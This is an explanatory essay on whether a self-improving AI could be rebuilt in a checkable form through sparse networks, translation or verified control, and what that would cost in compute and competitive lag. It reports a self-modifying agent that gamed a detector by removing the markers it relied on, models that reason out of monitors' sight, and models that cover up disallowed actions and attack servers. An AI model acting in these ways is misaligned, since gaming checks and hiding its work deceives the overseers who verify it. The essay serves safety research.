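# Could self-improving AI be slowly rebuilt in a checkable form while rivals race ahead?

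## What would it mean to rebuild a self-improving AI so that it can be checked?

Self-improving AI is AI that does a substantial part of the work of building its more capable successor. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that in 1965 the statistician Irving John Good proposed an "intelligence explosion", in which a sufficiently intelligent machine would redesign itself, with each version better at redesign than the one before. The systems that now come closest to this are neural networks, and nobody, including the companies that build them, can tell what a large neural network will do by looking inside it. One response is to rebuild such a system in a form that people, or the AI itself, can check before improving it further. The rebuild takes time and makes the system less capable, so a developer who does it may lose to one who doesn't.

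### Learned weights

A neural network is a very long calculation. Text enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The final result is a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. A leading system has billions of weights, and their values are set by training rather than by hand. During training, the network predicts the next fragment of some text, and a program compares the prediction with the real fragment and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have helped. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, treat this as the classic form of self-improvement in AI, in which people fix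 the architecture, the data and the objective, and a procedure finds the weights without human intervention.

A developer writes the training procedure and then finds out what it produced. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, gives an example. The company tracks its models' progress mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text held back from training (lower is better). On its current test set, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it has since dropped below 0.8. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared as it fell, and OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand that they would appear at those values.

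A developer can print out every weight in a model, but a weight of 0.37 means nothing by itself. Its effect depends on the numbers it multiplies and on what later layers do with the results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) starts from the further difficulty that one weight can belong to many circuits (parts of the network that each carry out one identifiable task) and contribute differently to each. An explanation of a weight that holds for computer code may therefore fail for English prose. By contrast, if a line in an ordinary program refuses any payment above a limit, a reader can tell what it will do for every possible amount without running the program.

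### Testing, interpreting and proving

"We checked the model" can describe quite different activities, which justify different claims. Suppose an AI makes payments and must never exceed a limit.

A developer can test the AI by sending it many requests and watching for violations. If *n* requests, drawn at random from the kind it will meet in use, produce no violations, the developer can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 3/*n*. After ten thousand clean tests, that limit is about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 300,000 violations in a billion decisions. AI agents already make decisions on that scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, monitoring software at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, analysed more than a billion of them in August 2026. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which fails if the AI can tell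 the two apart or if a user searches for a rare request that causes a violation.

Reading a model's written reasoning is a richer test, but it still relies on what the model outputs. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This test catches less as models do more of their work that way.

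Interpretation means looking inside the system for the mechanism, such as the part of the network that compares the amount with the limit, and finding out what happens if that part is removed. A good interpretation explains why the system behaves well, and so whether it would keep doing so in situations nobody has tried. But the evidence for an interpretation is experimental. Researchers disable a supposed circuit to see whether the ability disappears, or keep only the circuit to see whether the ability survives. They do this on sample inputs, so interpretation shares some of the weakness of testing.

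Large models have also proved hard to interpret fully. In December 2025 Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described how their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems with more direct practical benefits. A year later Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, from trying to break a model down into understandable components to work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Neither team concluded that a full explanation is impossible, and Lindsey's reasons include the urgency of present-day incidents. Still, specialists are putting off a complete explanation of the networks they already have, which is some reason to consider building a different kind.

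A proof establishes by logic that a property holds for every input in a stated range. For the payment system, the property would be that for all requests *x*, the amount *f*(*x*) is at most the limit *L*. In ordinary code, a single comparison can guarantee this. With billions of interacting weights, the reasoning quickly becomes unmanageable, and for many properties people care about, such as "does no harm", nobody knows how to write the formula to be proved. A proof also covers only the property in the formula, so an AI with a proven payment limit may still pay the wrong person.

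A *checkable design* is an architecture whose relevant behaviour people can verify by inspecting its structure or proving things about it, not only by testing. A *redesign* replaces an opaque system with a checkable one meant to do the same work.

### Three routes to a checkable design

One route is to train a new network under constraints that keep it readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram, Coxon and colleagues (2025) forced most of a network's weights to zero during training. A zero weight is a missing connection, so what remains looks more like a wiring diagram. They then compared a sparse model with an ordinary dense one (a model with nearly all its weights in use) that predicted text about equally well, cutting each down to the smallest circuit that could still do a given simple task. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller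 on average. When the researchers disabled only the few nodes in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed, which is good evidence that the network relied on those nodes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had an explanation that passed the study's checks, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

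With this approach, people can check the mechanisms behind particular behaviours, so far only simple ones. The remaining nonzero weights stay opaque, as does any behaviour that nobody has traced. A readable mechanism is not yet a proof, though it gives anyone attempting one a place to start. The constraint also makes the model less capable.

Another route is to translate the existing network into a readable form. Gao and colleagues made a start on this too, with what they call bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that convert the internal state of each into that of the other, so that a calculation could pass through a mixture of sparse and dense layers and still predict text well. The sparse model then serves as a readable stand-in for the dense one. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) is part of related work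 that breaks trained weights into sparse parts. Eventually someone, quite possibly an AI, would rewrite each circuit as a named function in program code until the network was no longer needed, but no leading system runs on such a translation.

Here people check the code translated from the network, and whatever the translation misses stays opaque. If the code reproduces 99% of the network's behaviour, the missing 1% might contain the ability that made the network useful, or a fault that checking was meant to find. A developer who switches to the code would lose that ability along with the fault. If the developer keeps running the network instead, both remain, and the code serves only as evidence about the network.

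The last route leaves the network as it is and constrains it from outside. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls this family of approaches *guaranteed safe AI* and defines it by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either as a proof or as a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation.

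Suppose an opaque network proposes valve settings for a chemical tank. The world model predicts the resulting pressure, the specification sets a maximum, and the verifier releases only settings that it can prove will keep the pressure below that maximum. If it finds no proof, a simple backup controller takes over. The tank is safe even if the network is malicious, provided the world model is right. The model need not be complete, but it has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and it should err towards caution where it is uncertain. A corroded pipe missing from the model voids the guarantee. The proof doesn't reveal the network's inner workings or any aims it may have, and it doesn't cover effects that the specification leaves out.

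This route is especially difficult for self-improvement because the output is another AI. A verifier might well prove that new training code does what its programmers intended, but the proof does not cover the weights that the code produces. Approving the successor itself would require a specification of an acceptable successor and a model of everything a more capable system might do. The obvious alternative is to contain each new generation in the same way, which works as long as no generation is clever enough to find an effect that the world model omits.

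### How far self-improvement has come

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", as quoted in Scientific American. AI has since taken on more of that work. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human review became a bottleneck, and a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it is merged.

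People still chose what to work on. In one experiment, they gave Claude agents an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rules. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

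Newer figures show that the human share is shrinking. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it with full autonomy.

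The outside evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remain in control, and METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Other researchers can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

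Human attention is now scarce. Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Attention is scarce in oversight too, and AI already does most of the checking of AI at Anthropic. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, Mint reports, and one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human.

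### How a fault could pass to the next generation

An opaque model can influence its successor through training as well as code. Weston and Foerster list methods in which a model generates its own training data, sets its own tasks and supplies its own reward signals. If a model that slightly overrates confident wrong answers grades its successor, it would train the successor to give more of them, and the successor might then grade the next generation. Anthropic's June report warns more generally that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood each time, until people lose control.

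Faults do not always pass from one generation of AI to the next. People test and correct each generation, and a capable model may repair faults as well as transmit them. Weston and Foerster build a hopeful case on this. They want humans to stay in the research as the AI's partners, with a chance to steer at every step, and they suggest that systems with superhuman skill in machine learning theory could even help produce provably safe AI. But steering requires someone to understand what the AI has done, and fifty transcripts a week give people little basis for that. If tests are the only barrier between generations, nothing stops a fault that the tests miss. A checkable design would add a different kind of barrier.

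### Who would choose the redesign

One decision-maker is the developer, a company that chooses what to build while competing with close rivals. Developers do sometimes give up time for safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to strengthen safeguards and security. Anthropic has also said that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A redesign would require a far larger sacrifice, because it would change the product as well as the schedule.

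The other party that could choose is an AI system that decides how to change itself. No system has that authority today. Weston and Foerster consider full recursive self-improvement, in which a system may alter its weights, data, objective, architecture and code, still theoretical. But an AI that leads a quarter of a laboratory's research presumably makes many small design decisions already, and it may be a short step from those to large ones.

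A developer would want a checkable design so that people can trust the AI. An AI with goals of its own would want one to be sure that its replacement keeps those goals, which researchers call the successor problem. A person can't follow a wiring diagram with ten million connections, but an AI perhaps could. A design might therefore be checkable for the AI but not for its developer, who would have to trust the AI's report of the result.

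Either way, a redesign takes compute and time that could have gone into improving capability, and competitors need not wait. Under what conditions can a developer, or an AI system, take on a redesign without falling too far behind?

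## How much capability does a checkable design cost?

The efficiency penalty, *k*, is how many times more compute a checkable design needs to match an opaque one. At *k* = 1, the checkable design needs no extra compute. At *k* = 100, a developer who can train an opaque model for $100 million needs $10 billion to train a checkable one that does the same work. Researchers have estimated something like *k* for a few designs. For others, they have measured a loss of accuracy that nobody has yet made up with more compute. The designs also differ in how much a person can check afterwards, so a low penalty may just mean that less of the model can be checked.

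### Training a network to be readable

The most direct estimate of how much capability is lost comes from OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, alternate between attention layers, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and layers of neurons, which process each position separately. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which left little room for training to spread one concept across many neurons.

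The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. For each task, the researchers used a pruning procedure to look for the fewest nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A node is a neuron, or a channel through which a layer reads or writes. The procedure attached an on/off switch to every node and froze the switched-off nodes at their average activity.

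The circuit for closing strings is small, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, an edge being a nonzero weight that joins two nodes. One neuron marks the start of the string by becoming active at either kind of opening quotation mark. Another records the type of mark, with a positive value for double and a negative value for single. When the string is about to end, an attention channel finds the marked position and copies the recorded type forward, which raises the score of the matching mark. The main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including those 9, so somebody might have found the mechanism just by tracing them.

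Understanding the network's circuit for nested lists let the researchers predict a fault that testing alone would have found only by chance. The network averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and closes two brackets instead of one if the average exceeds a threshold. A long list should dilute the average, so the researchers predicted that the network would close a long nested list with too few brackets. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. But this circuit's channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task beforehand. Each of the three circuits they examined by hand took them about a day of work.

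The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. For a company with customers, the compute for running a model matters as much as the compute for training it, because it recurs with every answer. A developer can recover capability by making a sparse network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, which also makes the circuits smaller. But most of the added weights are zeros, and current chips still use compute to multiply them.

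Gao and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They have had trouble keeping the networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes both the size limit and the compute cost as unsolved. In a summary of the work, Gao hopes more modestly to train one fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3 and learn from it how such systems think. Even that would be a big advance on explaining how a model handles quotation marks. Replying to the summary, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo remarked that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves a lot more than the two neurons and two attention channels used for that task.

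It is also unclear how much understanding the small circuits provide. Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) repeated the main experiment on English text and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then used the pruning procedure to search for a circuit that performs an absurd task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The procedure found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, although the network had presumably never learned the task. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had around 10 nodes.

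Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun must match the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Pruning often produced a circuit that did this. The full network can't have been working that way, because it gave the right answer an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender. Anyone who trusted the circuit would therefore have misunderstood the model. Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training, and used a harsher way of switching nodes off than Gao and colleagues did. Still, a developer who accepts a hundredfold penalty for checkability would want a check that avoids this error, and the better methods that Drori and others have in mind may well yield larger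 circuits.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* gets around the choice of task by asking when a single weight matters, across all the text the model handles. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight to zero, find the places where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restore the weight only where the rule applies. If *L*₀ is the loss of the intact model, *L*₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere and *L*ᵣ the loss with it restored under the rule, the rule recovers

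1 − (*L*ᵣ − *L*₀) / (*L*₁ − *L*₀)

of the weight's effect. A good rule has to recover at least 75%, while restoring the weight everywhere *except* where the rule applies may recover at most 25%. The rule may not apply to more than half of all positions, and it has to keep working on fresh text.

By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model were interpretable, as were 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), reported 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short explanation, though some may need a longer one.

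A design that needs far less extra compute appeared in 2026. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* presents a language model with 8 billion weights that passes its internal state through a layer of human-readable concepts before choosing each piece of text. The company reports that the model beats LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B on average while using less training compute, and comes within range of models that used 2 to 10 times as much. This suggests *k* could be close to 1, though LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B date from 2023 and developers have since learned to train more efficiently. A fair estimate would require a comparison with a dense model trained on the same data with the same methods.

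The buyer can also check much less. Guide Labs reports that more than 84% of the contribution to each output passes through the concept layer, so up to 16% bypasses it. An ordinary opaque network still activates the concepts. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the worry that if training rewards the model for activating the right labels, it may learn to display plausible concepts that have little to do with its decisions. The post is a pseudonymous first reaction, but one could test this by changing a concept and seeing whether the output changes as expected from its label.

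### Translating a network that already exists

A developer with a strong dense model would rather convert it into a sparse one than train a sparse model from scratch. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at this by building bridges between dense and sparse models. During training, they penalised errors in converting one model's activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) into the other's. They also ran hybrids that begin in one model and finish in the other, and adjusted the sparse model until the hybrids predicted the same text as the dense one. With *L* layers there are 2ᴸ possible mixtures, so they trained only on hybrids that switch once.

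Gao and colleagues tested the translation by changing the "type of quotation mark" channel in the sparse model and carrying the change across the bridge to the dense model. The dense model, which had just read a string opened with a double quotation mark, became much more likely to close it with a single one. A similar edit to a different task worked less well. The models had only four layers. The bridge also doesn't remove the compute needed to train the sparse model. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by translating only what a model does in a narrow area, such as deception or refusal, but a developer would then have to know in advance which areas matter.

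Researchers have tried another kind of translation on much larger models. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. This always loses some information, and researchers measure the loss by putting the rewritten activations back into the model and checking how much worse it predicts text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from an earlier OpenAI team led by Leo Gao, reports this test on GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. With the rewritten activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. That amounts to a *k* of about 10 for translating the activations at a single point and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

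Translating every layer loses more capability. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic replaced all the neuron layers of an 18-layer model with readable features. The new model's most likely next word matched the original's on roughly half of their test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they added correction terms that made up the difference. That is reasonable for research, but a redesign that kept those terms would still contain parts that nobody has translated.

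Features also turned out to be less clearly defined than they first looked. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams mapping the same model found different features, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text with no apparent connection to God. Such maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

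This history helps explain why Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. Lindsey wants to explain incidents such as cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Even a partial answer is useful to someone investigating what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a server. The team has had more success turning internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this in monitoring, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

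In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire made the most forceful case that dense networks hardly need translating. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers had misread their evidence. For example, he says that a well-known neuron in an image model, which responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, detects a V shape. People had taken it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023 and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. According to passages quoted in *I Can See Everything*, roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the newer Qwen3-32B have one main job, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

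If that holds up, checking a network might consist mostly of reading it, much of which AI could do, and *k* would be close to 1. But "one main job" is a looser standard than Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's, which almost no weights in dense models met. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as saying the work was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda mainly doubts that the interpretation is complete. A neuron for pointed objects could play a part in a harmful plan when it fires together with another neuron, and a list of what each neuron usually does would not reveal it. Cammarata calls the audit of Qwen preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come. For now, the essay gives good reason to expect that interpreting networks will take less work, but little reason to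 expect guarantees.

### Proving things about a network

Programs called verifiers can already prove some facts about neural networks. Suppose we want to prove that an image classifier will recognise a stop sign even if every pixel gets slightly lighter or darker. The verifier gives each pixel a range of values, works out the range each neuron in the first layer could take, and continues layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the classifier is right for every image in the range, including those nobody has tested.

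Ranges don't capture how numbers depend on each other. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but subtracting the ranges gives anything from −2 to 2. Over many layers this extra width builds up until the output ranges are too wide to prove anything. Exact methods avoid this by considering cases separately. A common type of neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on, so a network with *n* such neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 of these neurons each. Checking every case individually would have meant about 10⁹⁰ checks, but its method ruled out most cases early. The paper also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

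Verifiers can handle much larger networks if they use looser bounds. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But the properties to be proved are narrow, typically that the label for one particular image stays the same when its pixels change slightly. Verifiers can't check a claim like "this model never helps to hide a fault in its successor", because there is no formula that states it.

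Developers can make networks easier to verify by training them to keep the ranges narrow, but this clearly lowers accuracy. De Palma and colleagues (2024), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, trained classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Their best network trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255 classified about 53% of the pictures correctly and was provably stable against such changes on about 35%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% correctly but have no such guarantee. Nobody knows how much compute would close the gap, or whether any amount would, so these results don't give a value of *k*.

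Proofs about a network may be easier when its mechanisms are readable. Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved lower limits on the accuracy of tiny transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. They could prove a limit by checking every input, or write a much shorter proof using what they knew about the mechanism. The shorter proofs required more understanding and usually gave weaker guarantees, because small unexplained errors added up. Those errors would be a serious obstacle in a large network. They might be less of a problem in a sparse network with fewer stray interactions, but nobody has shown this at a useful size.

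Guaranteed safe AI avoids most of these difficulties, because its verifier checks proposed actions without examining the network's weights. The network keeps all its capability, but the system as a whole can do less, because it can't carry out even a good action unless the verifier proves it safe. This restriction may rule out few useful actions in a chemical plant with well-understood physics, but it could rule out nearly everything a general assistant does, since hardly any useful advice comes with a proof that following it is harmless.

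The main objection concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are only about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as strong as the model that connects the two. For many of the dangers people care about, nobody has such a model or the measurements it would need. For example, proving that a machine will never produce a harmful strand of DNA would require predicting from the sequence alone what the DNA does inside a human body. Supporters of the approach can answer that AI could help write a cautious, probabilistic world model. That answer works for narrow systems, but for an AI that designs its successor, caution would mean rejecting nearly every design.

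The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is the clearest example of what happens when a program must prove that a change to itself is worthwhile before making it. The program contains a formal description of its own code, its hardware, its surroundings and its goal. While one part works on ordinary tasks, another searches for a proof that changing the code would serve the goal better than leaving it alone and searching further. The machine rewrites itself only when it finds such a proof, and it can change any part of itself, including the proof searcher. Within its assumptions, it never makes a change for the worse in expectation. But more than twenty years later, no Gödel machine does useful work. Some good changes have no proof, as Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply, and for most of the others a proof would be hopelessly long or need facts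 about the world that nobody can write down.

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 dropped the proof requirement. Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues started with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands. The agent rewrites its own program, but the language model's weights stay fixed. The system tests each new version on coding tasks, adds working versions to an archive, and picks the parents of later versions from that archive. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

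The idea produced nothing when it required proofs, but more than doubled a score when tests replaced them. However, a system can pass a test without doing what the test is meant to check. When the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from pretending to have used tools, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on. The researchers caught this because the agent's program was ordinary code that a person could read. They could not have found the change that way if it had been in the model's weights.

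### Keeping the reasoning in words

Many of today's models offer some legibility with almost no loss of capability. They solve hard problems by first writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which a person or another AI can read. The steps aren't a full record of the computation, so this falls well short of a checkable design, but they often reveal a plan to cheat before the model carries it out.

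Keeping the steps readable means accepting lower accuracy or using more compute, since training for correct answers alone tends to make them harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained models on school mathematics. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose most, but people checking the solutions made more mistakes. When they also rewarded solutions that a weaker model could verify, the text stayed readable, but accuracy rose only about half as much. Guan, Wang, Carroll and colleagues described a milder trade-off in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). A smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its misbehaviour is easier to spot. This takes extra compute for every answer, which Guan and colleagues call a "monitorability tax".

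A developer who requires a model to reason in words also gives up any capability it would gain by reasoning without them. Hao, Sukhbaatar, Su and colleagues (2024) tested wordless reasoning with Coconut, a small model that feeds its internal state back into itself without choosing a word. On school mathematics it got 34% of problems right, against 43% for the same model with written reasoning. On a logic puzzle where it helps to keep several possibilities open, it got 97% against 78%, and needed far fewer steps. So in 2024, giving up wordless reasoning meant losing little capability on some tasks and a fair amount on others.

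The leading models still write out their reasoning, but they depend on it less. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, much as Anthropic found with Claude Mythos 5.2. As models get better at reasoning silently, developers who require them to reason in words will give up more capability. According to Mathur, Anthropic now assesses how monitorable a significant algorithmic advance is before using it in training. It is not publicly known whether the company has ever rejected one because of that assessment.

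### Is the penalty inherent?

A *k* of 100 to 1,000 would rule out a redesign for any company with rivals. The prospects for a redesign therefore depend largely on whether that figure is inherent to readable networks or results from the chips and effort that people have so far given them.

There is good evidence that part of this penalty is avoidable. When only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, 999 of every 1,000 multiplications are wasted. Current chips perform them anyway, because their fastest circuits work on solid blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues report that Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on the units built for dense blocks and about 60 trillion on its other units. They found that the slower units, which can skip zeros, finish sooner once fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero. If that advantage kept growing in proportion as the share of nonzero weights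 fell, a network with 0.1% nonzero weights would run about ten times faster on those units, and the penalty for running the model would fall to a factor of between 10 and 100.

Training is harder to speed up. Each training step involves three large multiplications of roughly equal size, and sparse weights speed up only two of them. The third calculates how every weight should change, including the zeros, since any of them might need to become nonzero again. Even if the first two took no time, training would be at most three times faster. Gao and colleagues think the third multiplication could be approximated or spread over many steps, but nobody has shown that this works at scale.

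They also say that they chose quick experiments over efficient software. Many neurons in their models die during training and contribute nothing. Drori's reimplementation, the work of one person on a fellowship, trained about three times faster. Engineers have designed chips and software around dense networks for more than a decade, so a new method with only a handful of researchers behind it is probably still far from its best.

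Hardware also gives a reason to think the penalty is inherent. A chip that handles scattered weights needs wiring that can carry any number to any place, which takes up room that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. For this reason, Gao and colleagues believe that even purpose-built hardware would leave networks like theirs behind dense ones. Some existing chips compromise by skipping two zeros in every group of four, but this gives at most a twofold gain, and a readable network needs to be far sparser.

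The theory of superposition holds that a dense network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which causes a little interference. The network is then in effect a compressed version of a larger, tidier one. A developer who wants the tidy version needs enough computing power for its full size, and better chips won't change that. If Cammarata's essay is right that networks mostly group related things and seldom pack in unrelated ones, there is less to decompress, and the penalty for readability should be smaller than the sparse models suggest. The evidence so far doesn't settle whether the essay is right. Even in the sparse models, Gao and colleagues found some concepts spread over several nodes, and they suspect that a small amount of superposition may be useful to any network.

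Good engineering could probably cut the penalty for running a sparse network by a factor of about ten, and perhaps by less for training one. Getting from there to a *k* of 2 or 3 would take a new idea, possibly one that combines sparsity with "mixture of experts" designs, which already switch on only part of a network at a time. Scale is the larger unknown, because every direct estimate for a readable design comes from models far smaller than the ones that now help to build their successors. Wider sparse networks had better trade-offs between capability and readability, which is a reason to hope that *k* shrinks with size. But harder tasks need bigger circuits, and Gao and colleagues allow that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, in which case no amount of compute would make them readable.

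## How far behind would a developer fall, and what does being first win?

A developer can fall behind its rivals by stopping work for a while, by needing more compute for every model, or by improving more slowly from then on. A redesign may cause all three. A pause sets the developer back by at most its own length, but the need for extra compute lasts as long as the design does, and slower progress puts the developer further behind every year.

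### What a pause costs

OpenAI has acknowledged that a recent pause made it less competitive, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). The company stopped training and testing its most capable models after a fault in the network filters let one of its internal models connect to the internet during training on September 20, 2026. It resumed training 11 days later. Anthropic's delay before its next main training run is longer, at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers this delay substantial because the leading US developers are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

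Anthropic probably gave up more by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that the company likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But the lag may be shorter than the delay, because a company can use a model in its own research while withholding it from customers, and researchers can keep testing ideas at small scale while a big training run waits. Neither helps a developer whose new design needs more compute.

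### Turning a penalty into a lag

Suppose a rival trains an opaque model today with an amount of compute *F*. A checkable model that does the same work needs *kF*. If better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability by a factor *g* each year, then after *L* years the checkable model needs only *kF*/*g*ᴸ. A developer with the same budget as the rival can afford it once this has fallen to *F*, which happens when *g*ᴸ = *k*. The lag in years is therefore

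*L* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

A reasonable central value for *g* is 6, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models, each with one training recipe, to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone, and credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. The estimate ranges from about 4 with Llama 2 to about 20 with Llama 3.1, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50. When they followed the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was 9.

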